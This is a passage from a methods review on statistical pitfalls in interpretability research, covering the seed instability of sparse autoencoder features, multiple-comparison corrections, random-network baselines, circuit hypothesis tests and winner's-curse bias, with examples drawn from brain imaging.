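*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two training seeds and described its results as robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between individual features. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They paired the features to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors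 both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Overlap fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement in GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries and without TopK. Paulo and Belrose found that some features with no counterpart in the other autoencoder had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still disappear when someone retrains the autoencoder.

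In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study. Differences in the models and dictionaries probably explain this, because both groups found that changing how they paired features made little difference.

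Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some of the features that kept reappearing did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more of the unstable features because those were active less often. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

The unstable features differed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and each training run seems to produce a different pair. This resembles the case of similar neurons, where the group is reproducible but its individual members aren't. A localization claim about unstable features would therefore be safer if it named the region instead of a single feature.

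A researcher who wants to name a single feature can retrain the autoencoder with new seeds and count how often the feature reappears. A few retrainings can show that a feature is unstable, but not that it is stable. If the feature reappears in all five retrainings, the 95% lower confidence bound on its reappearance rate is only 55%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 95% would take 59 retrainings, with the feature reappearing in every one.

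## Testing many components at once

A search for the source of a behavior may cover 32 layers in a mid-sized language model, 144 heads in GPT-2 small, 32,491 edges in one common graph of the same model, or 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads at the 5% level for an effect that none of them has. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so about 7 heads will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among $m$ tests is

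$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m,$$

which is 81% for 32 layers and 99.9% for 144 heads. For the neurons, the researcher should expect about 17,400 false positives. Correlation between components doesn't change these expected numbers, but it makes false positives come in bunches, so one sample of prompts may give none and the next may give 30.

The best-known demonstration comes from brain imaging. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with that during rest in every voxel, a small block of the image. At a threshold of p < 0.001, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.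 A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would fall below that threshold by chance. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even with the permitted error rate relaxed to 25%.

### Three ways to correct

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. It controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of one or more false positives in the whole set. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so with $m$ tests at level $\alpha/m$,

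$$P(\text{any false positive}) \le m \times \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha.$$

This is true however the tests are related. The last column below shows how many prompts each test needs for 80% power, compared with a single uncorrected test, if the averages are roughly normal.

| Components | Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold | Standard errors from zero | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 0.0016 | 3.16 | 2.0 times |
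| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.00035 | 3.58 | 2.5 times |
| Edges in GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 0.0000015 | 4.81 | 4.1 times |
| Neurons in Gemma 3 4B | 348,160 | 0.00000014 | 5.26 | 4.7 times |

The number of independent prompts needed grows slowly with the number of components tested. Testing every neuron in Gemma takes fewer than five times as many prompts as testing one neuron chosen in advance.

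The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. The researcher then reports the components with the $k$ smallest p-values. Here is an invented example with ten heads and $q = 0.05$.

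| Rank | p-value | Limit at this rank | Significant without correction | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | yes | no | no |
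| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | no | no | no |
| 9 | 0.470 | 0.045 | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0.820 | 0.050 | no | no | no |

The head at rank 3 misses its limit but is still included, because the head at rank 5 is within its limit. If none of the ten heads had an effect, a cutoff of 0.024 would let through 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 heads on average. Five heads passed, so the estimated false share is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. At a cutoff of 0.048, it would be 0.48/7, or 6.9%, which is above 5%. The guarantee applies to the whole list, averaged over many studies. A researcher who picks one interesting head from the list of five can't claim a 5% error rate for that head.

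The procedure also needs some assumption about how the tests are related. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, note that it works for independent tests and for a large class of positively related ones. For any other dependence, they point to the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which divides every limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, or 2.9 for ten tests and 5.6 for 144. In the example, only the first head would pass, one fewer than with Bonferroni. Positive dependence isn't guaranteed in a transformer, because heads that back each other up may have negatively correlated scores. In simulations by Burns and colleagues, however, the ordinary procedure kept the false discovery rate within its target.

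A permutation test on the maximum statistic learns the dependence from the data. It flips signs at random, like the cluster test for layers, but gives each head its own p-value. *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes the flipping for brain scans of several people, and it carries over to heads scored on several prompts. The researcher calculates a t-statistic $T_j$ for every head, flips the sign of all the heads' scores on randomly chosen prompts, and records the largest absolute t-statistic that results, $T_{\max}$. After $B$ rounds of flipping, head $j$'s corrected p-value is

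$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\max}^{(b)} \ge |T_j|\}}{B + 1}.$$

The test controls the family-wise error rate because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its maximum passes the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, another brain-imaging paper, explains. Flipping whole prompts preserves the correlations between heads. The test assumes that a head with no effect is equally likely to score +0.3 or −0.3 on a prompt. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should flip all prompts from the same template together.

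The permutation test is usually the best choice for correlated components when the aim is to identify particular ones. If the 144 heads formed 12 groups of 12, with nearly identical scores within each group, there would be only about 12 separate tests, and the permutation threshold would be near 2.86 standard errors. Bonferroni would still require 3.58, which takes about 43% more prompts for the same power. Bennett and colleagues make the same point about neighboring voxels. Benjamini-Hochberg is more useful for producing a long list of candidates for further testing, when a few false ones do little harm.

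When components are too similar to separate, the researcher can test them in groups before testing them individually. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) arranges a network's units in a tree and tests each group using the largest test statistic among its units. The method controls the family-wise error rate over the whole tree. To keep that rate at 5% across several layers, the researcher has to divide the 5% among them. Testing each of 32 layers at the full 5% would give a bound of 160%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

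The number of tests includes every option the researcher tried. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) studied 192 heads in part of Gemma 4 31B and reports that four heads chosen by ablation were all among the 38 with the highest scores for copying text. This would happen by chance with probability 0.0013. But there were three kinds of score to choose from, and the cutoff could have been 30 or 50 heads instead of 38. When a permutation test repeated this whole search on shuffled scores, the p-value rose tenfold to 0.013, so the overlap is still unlikely to be chance.

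### Comparing a network with random ones

Correcting for multiple tests protects against chance findings, but a result far beyond chance can still have nothing to do with what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) shows this with a BERT whose weights were random. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

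The researchers deliberately omitted a correction for multiple comparisons, and according to the paper, the weak correlations probably wouldn't survive one. The probe's result is harder to dismiss. Random layers scramble the vectors for "wonderful" and "awful" but don't make them identical, so a probe can still learn which words go with good reviews. The association between activations and sentiment is real, so testing more sentences would make it more significant, and no correction would remove it. But it doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment.

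The paper separates four kinds of failure. Estimation error covers variation across datasets, seeds and settings, as well as missing corrections. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims. The random BERT example involves both estimation error and this mismatch. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest failure because neither corrections nor larger samples help with it.

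To deal with the mismatch, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_{\text{null}}^{(b)}$ is the score of randomized copy $b$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The paper tested this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomized copies of the network for each. On sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomized networks. The gap widened toward the later layers, so a more sensitive test might find a difference there. On parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the randomized networks. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors and remains after they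 pass through random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The randomized copies kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the layers above them. A probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. With randomized layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. Probes on the trained layers did better than probes on the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. So the trained layers do add spatial information, but a comparison with guessing would have counted information already in the token vectors as the layers' contribution.

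Null models differ in what they test. Randomizing one block tests whether that block's training matters, using a partly trained checkpoint tests whether the property appears late in training, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is memorizing. Many of these controls need no retraining, so they are practical for large models.

With a Bonferroni correction, testing more components requires more random networks for comparison. The smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is 1/101, or 0.0099. At the 0.05 level, correcting for 12 layers requires p-values as low as 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 random networks. Correcting for 144 heads requires at least 2,879. Researchers can avoid this increase by using the maximum statistic. They put the layers on a common scale, record only the largest score over all layers for each random network, and compare the trained network's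 layers with those maxima, so 100 random networks are enough for any number of layers.

### When every component has an effect

All of these corrections face a serious objection when the null hypothesis is that a component has no effect. Burns and colleagues point out that a neural network's output is a deterministic function of all its inputs, so changing any input changes the output at least slightly. The hypothesis of exactly no effect is therefore always false. The same applies to heads and neurons, apart from those that are switched off. If every null hypothesis is false, there can be no false positives, and a correction only increases the amount of data needed for every component to become significant.

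With enough prompts, even a very small effect can pass a Bonferroni threshold. For example, a head might have an average effect of 0.01 on the landmark prompts, 1/200 of head A's, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100,000 independent prompts, its average is 6.3 standard errors from zero, which passes the Bonferroni threshold for testing every neuron in Gemma.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can still leave a long list of significant components. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how far 96 heads in four layers shifted their attention toward a passage of text. After correction, 94 of the 96 shifts were still significant, so the paper calls correction uninformative. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) scored 1,600 heads on 100 texts, including control positions where the heads should have had no consistent effect on the decision under study. Even at these positions, 591 heads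 had significant effects after Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 309 in one direction and 282 in the other. Some heads sharpen or flatten the model's predictions everywhere, which affects any measure based on logits. For one kind of decision, 975 heads still had a significant effect after subtracting each head's effect at the control positions.

Brain researchers have had the same problem. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* describes a study that scanned a few people 100 times each during a simple visual task. With the usual five to ten runs, only a small fraction of the brain appeared active, but the number of active voxels kept growing as the analysis included more runs.

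The objection to correction applies only to the null hypothesis of exactly zero effect. A researcher who claims that a behavior is localized to certain heads is claiming more than a nonzero effect, so the test should use a null hypothesis that could be true and that would contradict the claim.

One such hypothesis is that the effect is too small to matter:

$$H_0: |\mu_j| \le \delta.$$

The researcher chooses $\delta$ in advance, perhaps as 5% of the behavior's total size, and tests whether the average effect is significantly beyond it. For the five landmark heads with $\delta = 0.2$, the one-sided p-values are 0.0008 for head A, 0.11 for head B and 0.0007 for head C. Heads A and C pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01, while heads D and E have averages inside the margin. Under this test, the head with a true effect of 0.01 would become less likely to pass as the number of prompts grew. Most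 heads in a network probably have effects within a reasonable margin, so false positives are possible again and the researcher needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

Comparing a component with others tests whether it stands out. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, the head of most interest shifted its attention by 0.155, about 50 standard errors from zero. But 6 of the 72 heads in the control layers shifted at least as far, so the shift is real but not very unusual. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removes a direction from a model's activations and compares the damage with that from removing each of 500 random directions at the same layer, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.002. The study ran eight such tests and corrected them with the Holm procedure, a slightly less strict form of Bonferroni that multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. All the corrected values were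 at most 0.02. Huang's random groups of heads in GPT-2 small are the same kind of control.

Random components used as a baseline must be comparable to the component being tested. Heads in the same layer receive the same inputs, so they tend to behave alike, and a group of heads concentrated in one layer may differ from randomly chosen heads only because of its layer. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) controls for this by shuffling head labels only within each layer.

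Finally, comparing against random networks tests whether training produced the effect. A head could pass this test and still have too small an effect to matter, or be no more important than its neighbors, so a strong localization claim may need more than one of these comparisons.

### Circuits against random circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built such null hypotheses for whole circuits. They tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, in small transformers compiled from known programs, so the right answer was known. Researchers had found the other four by hand:

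- the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small;
- a circuit in the same model that completes a range of years with a later year;
- an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, in a small transformer;
- a circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation, also in a small transformer.

Three of the tests used by Shi and colleagues are strict. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. They allowed the circuit to outperform the full model between 40% and 60% of the time. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still related to the full model's. If the circuit is entirely responsible for the behavior, the two should be unrelated.

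The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured how much the circuit's output changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. They counted an edge of the original circuit as unnecessary if they could reject the hypothesis that removing it changes the output more than removing at least 90% of these random edges. They used a Bonferroni correction because they tested every edge.

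The synthetic circuits behaved as expected. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Python circuit passed only the minimality test. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the years circuit and about 20% of the edges of the indirect-object circuit with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

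A circuit passes these strict tests when they find no significant fault, so small samples and Bonferroni corrections make passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault, so a failure is better evidence than a pass. The equivalence test can also fail a circuit over differences that may not matter in practice, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail.

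Their two flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit matches the full model better than at least 90% of random circuits do. To show this at the 5% level, the circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100. Both circuits from GPT-2 small did so even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, and the other two did so against random circuits with 30%. These results rule out the idea that the published circuits are arbitrary subsets of the network.

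The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. Removing the circuit did more damage in all four cases when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When they came from the whole model, and so could share edges with the published circuit, the results were mixed. For the two GPT-2 small circuits, patching out the entire model did less damage than patching out the circuit alone. This did not happen when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of patching them. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

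### Testing while the search continues

Researchers often check their results after 100 prompts, check again after 500, and stop when the effect looks convincing. Each check is another chance of a false positive. If there is no effect, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false positive about 14% of the time. With ten batches the rate is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of batches grows.

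Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a remedy from sequential statistics to patching and circuit experiments. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each prompt, that all contain the true average $\theta$ with 95% probability:

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 0.95.$$

The researcher can therefore look as often as necessary and stop at any time. The simplest version spends a little of the 5% error rate at each step. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after $n$ prompts extends

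$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2} \times 0.05$$

to either side of the average. The amounts $\delta_n$ add up to exactly 0.05 over all $n$. After 2,000 prompts, $b_n$ is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval of the same type that is valid only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

A second version gives a much tighter interval when scores vary little. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, it tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against $m$. Each score $Y_t$ multiplies this capital by $1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)$, where $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval therefore excludes every $m$ for which the capital has reached 20.

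Asiaee tested both versions on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 3 to 13 heads. The score was the share of the model's normal behavior that returned when the researcher restored the circuit's activations in a corrupted run. For the 13-head circuit, the average score was 0.972. The betting version needed 102 prompts to establish that the average was at least 0.90, and the simpler version needed 1,875. After 2,000 prompts, the betting interval extended about 0.005 to either side.

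When a researcher scans $K$ components and reports the best, Asiaee recommends giving each one $1/K$ of the error rate. For the simpler version with 144 heads and 2,000 prompts, this widens the interval from 0.070 to 0.078 on either side, so most of the extra width comes from checking the results repeatedly rather than from the number of heads. Methods that control the false discovery rate at any stopping time also exist, but Asiaee leaves applying them to component scans for future work.

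The guarantee assumes independent prompts, and prompts built from a few templates aren't independent. It also requires bounded scores, and Asiaee sets negative recoveries to zero. A head whose effect averages zero but varies by 0.1 from prompt to prompt would then have an average recovery of about 0.04, so in a scan of single heads, a recovery above zero isn't evidence that a head matters. The 3-head circuit recovered 0.964, nearly as much as the 13-head one, so a precise estimate of recovery doesn't establish which heads belong in the circuit.

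### How often researchers correct

Some recent studies correct for multiple comparisons. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg where it tests several layers, and treats each random seed as one observation. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) corrects across 95 tests, of which 63 remain significant, and reports that its main conclusions hold under three other ways of grouping the tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) corrects its final experiments across 18 combinations of model and intervention, of which 14 remain significant, but does not correct across individual heads. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) corrects its newer experiments and acknowledges that its correction does not fully cover an older set of tests on attention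 heads.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs, a method designed for correlated predictors. For every feature, the researcher generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the outcome. A regression then receives both the features and their copies. If $W_j$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ minus that of its copy, an irrelevant feature is as likely to have a negative $W_j$ as a positive one. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold at which

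$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q.$$

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M for a relationship to the sentiment of film reviews. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129. The guarantee depends on the copies being realistic, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which poorly describes features that are zero most of the time. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features carry no relevant signal, but the regression's L1 penalty may have excluded relevant features that resemble selected ones.

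Enkhbayar writes that interpretability researchers often report correlations without correcting for multiple tests, but gives no count. There seems to be no published count for localization studies. *Position* (2026) comes closest, but it audited ten interpretability papers for disclosure of causal assumptions, not for correction. Counts exist in other fields. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 studies of a technique for training classifiers on unbalanced data. Of these, 27 used a corrected procedure, 19 ran several tests without correcting, and 19 ran no test. In brain imaging, Bennett and colleagues found that 143 of 490 studies from five journals had not corrected. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not.

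## Choosing the best component and measuring it on the same data

Correcting for multiple tests can show that a component has an effect, but it doesn't make the measured size of that effect accurate. Researchers usually report the component with the highest score, and a component often comes first partly because noise raised its score. The reported score is therefore too high on average, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

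Imagine a model with 32 layers in which a probe works equally well everywhere, with a true AUROC of 0.70. If each measured value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected value of the highest one is

$$0.70 + 2.07 \times 0.02 \approx 0.741.$$

The factor 2.07 is the average maximum of 32 independent standard normal numbers, and it grows slowly with the number of components. On fresh data, the winning layer would score 0.70 on average, so its lead of 0.04 would disappear.

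| Components | Number | Average maximum, in standard errors | Inflation with an error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 2.07 | 0.041 |
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 2.63 | 0.053 |
| Neurons in Gemma 3 4B | 348,160 | 4.65 | 0.093 |

The inflation is usually smaller in practice. If one layer really is better by 0.10, it is chosen nearly every time, so noise has little influence on the choice. Correlated errors also reduce the inflation, because an error shared by all layers shifts their scores equally and doesn't affect which one is chosen. If every pair of layers has an error correlation of $r$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, so a correlation of 0.95 reduces it from 0.041 to 0.009. If the correlation is 0.95 between adjacent layers and declines with distance, the inflation is about 0.02.

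### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists debated this problem at length in 2009. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called it "double dipping", which means using the same data to select part of the brain and to measure the effect there.

In one demonstration, researchers used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels that differed between conditions, then split the data into a training half and a test half. A classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Once they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy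 for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. So the finding about the task was an artifact, and the finding about the kind of object was real but exaggerated. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by using all the prompts to choose neurons and then cross-validating a probe on those neurons.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis.

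*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles that reported correlations between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. Of the 53 that responded, 28 had selected voxels for their correlation with the trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels. To show the consequences, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of noise, and kept the voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. At that sample size, only correlations above about 0.7 pass the threshold. Averaging the selected voxels then cancels most of the noise unrelated to the trait, so the final correlation is close to 1.

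Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. With 20 people, a correlation must be at least 0.68 to reach p < 0.001, so a true correlation of 0.3 can be significant only if the correlation in the sample is more than twice as large. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.32 is enough.

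The same applies to heads. If a head's true effect is 3 standard errors, it passes an uncorrected test in 85% of samples, and its average estimate in those samples is 9% too high. With a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, it passes in only 28% of samples, and its average estimate in those samples is 40% too high. Correction reduces false positives but increases the average overestimate among effects that pass, so researchers who correct have even more reason to measure the effect again on new data.

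### How large the bias is in published probes

In some studies the bias is small. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read spelling properties, such as a word's last letter, from 12 layers in each of 16 language models. They compared the best layer's accuracy with the accuracy they got when they chose the layer on other data. The difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task.

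The measured differences are about as large as sampling error would lead us to expect. Each task had about 800 examples, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.014. If 12 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-scoring layer would look better than it is by 0.023 on average, though real layers meet neither condition. The measured differences may be slightly too low, because Acharya and colleagues chose a layer using probes trained partly on the examples they later used for testing.

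The bias can also be large enough to reverse a conclusion. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* found an average difference of 0.034, but in one case it was 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output layer when chosen by its test score, but did clearly worse when chosen on separate validation data. For one model on an Alzheimer's dataset, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. That test set had 159 recordings from only four people, so its scores were much noisier than scores from 159 independent recordings would be.

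Both studies subtract the score of a layer chosen on other data from the highest test score. If the chosen layer is truly worse than the one with the highest test score, part of the difference is a real gap in performance, so these figures can overstate the winner's curse.

### Selecting on one set and measuring on another

The simplest remedy is to split the prompts into a discovery set $D$ and a held-out set $H$. The researcher chooses the component with the highest average on $D$ and reports its average on $H$:

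$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s_j(x), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} s_{\hat{\jmath}}(x).$$

The noise in $H$ did not affect the choice, so the reported average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen component's effect. That component may still not be the best one. Halving the data also makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

This is a serious cost for brain researchers. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, which Kriegeskorte, Vul and three others wrote after the dispute, the statistician Thomas Nichols objects that research budgets are too small to scan twice as many people. Interpretability researchers can usually generate another thousand prompts cheaply, so they have little excuse not to.

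The selection and measurement sets must be independent in the way the claim requires. If both contain prompts from the same templates, a head that responds to a quirk of one template will do well on both. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) avoids this by using different names and sentence templates for selecting heads and for measuring their effect. New prompts are enough to test a claim about one model, but a claim about models in general must be tested on models that were not used for selection.

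When examples are scarce, nested cross-validation uses them more efficiently. With five folds, the researcher:

1. sets aside one fifth of the examples;
2. scores every layer by ordinary cross-validation within the other four fifths, and chooses the best;
3. trains a probe at that layer on all four fifths and tests it on the fifth set aside;
4. repeats this for each fifth and averages the five test scores.

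The result estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe performs. It doesn't measure the performance of any single layer, because each round may choose a different one. If the five rounds choose layers 14, 15, 19, 22 and 23, the performance estimate is still valid, but the researcher has no basis for singling out one layer.

Researchers can also avoid selection by fixing the layer in advance. Armstrong and colleagues did this for nearly all their models by using the layer at half depth. If researchers do select a layer, publishing the curve across all layers helps. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) chose layer 19 on validation data and froze that choice before testing. Its curve plateaus from about layer 16 to layer 23, so readers can see that the result doesn't depend on one layer.

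### Controls with the same number of heads in the same layers

A held-out score shows how large an effect is, but not whether other components would have done as well. To test that, researchers need control sets with the same number of components in each layer as the selected set. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) drew 120 such sets at random for each random seed. If a selected set had two heads in layer 10 and one in each of layers 15 and 19, so did every control set.

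One random control set is not enough to judge the effect of selected heads. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, removed random sets of heads from the same layers as a set that supposedly caused biased answers. The share of biased answers then ranged from 0.641 to 1.000, depending on the random set. A researcher with a single control could therefore have reported that the selected heads increase bias, reduce it or have no effect. Alam used ten sets per model. That was enough to reveal this spread but not to reach p < 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value with ten draws is 1/11.

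Dahiya and Blondin used a stricter control to study an error Pythia models make early in training, which is completing sentences about two people with the wrong name. They selected heads that contribute to this error and compared them with 200 control sets of heads, matched by layer and by six measured properties such as attention to each name. In the official model with 160 million parameters, replacing the selected heads' outputs improved the logit difference by 1.092, while the control sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. In a separately trained model of the same size, the improvement was 0.319, barely above the best control set's 0.316. On a second measure, which also required the right name to beat an unrelated one, at least one control set did better than the selected heads (p = 0.015).

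Matching on this many properties changes the question somewhat, because heads that attend to the same names and promote the same answer may perform the same function. A small gap between the selected and matched heads could therefore mean that the function extends beyond the selected heads.

### Head ablation in GPT-2 small

Huang's study of attention heads, an example in the first section, uses a held-out set and both kinds of control. Huang gave GPT-2 small four random common words, then the first three again, and the task was to predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 such sequences and split them in half before measuring any head. On the first half, Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn, recorded how much the log-probability of the right word fell, and selected the five heads with the largest drops.

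On the other half, the average drop was 0.412 nats, as reported earlier (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), compared with 0.029 for 1,000 random groups of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 groups matched by layer. No group of either kind reached 0.412, so both p-values were 0.001, about the smallest possible with 1,000 draws.

Huang never removed five heads together, so each group's score is an average of single-head effects. The controls needed almost no extra computation, since all 144 effects were already available. But the experiment can't detect cases where one head makes up for the loss of another.

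The winner's curse had little influence on this result. The rankings of all 144 heads from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. If scores from two halves have a correlation of $R$, a head far above average in the first half will on average keep a fraction $R$ of its lead in the second. Huang's figure is a rank correlation, so this applies only roughly, but it suggests that the selected heads lost very little of their lead.

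#### Two ways to get a misleading score

A held-out set doesn't protect against measuring the wrong thing. The faulty code that Huang audited put none of the correct heads in its top five, but its ranking could have been just as repeatable as the correct one, because the faulty code also has a definite effect on every prompt. Huang added automatic tests to check that the corrected version zeroes one head's values and nothing else.

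Accuracy would also have been a poor measure, because it can stay the same when log-probability changes. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying sequences right, and its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of 0.44. A drop of 0.412 nats lowers that to 0.29, but the model still gets the sequence right if that word remains the most probable one. In the comparison task, adding two numbers, the model got every sum wrong, so accuracy couldn't fall any further whatever Huang removed.

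#### A repeatable ranking and a weaker claim

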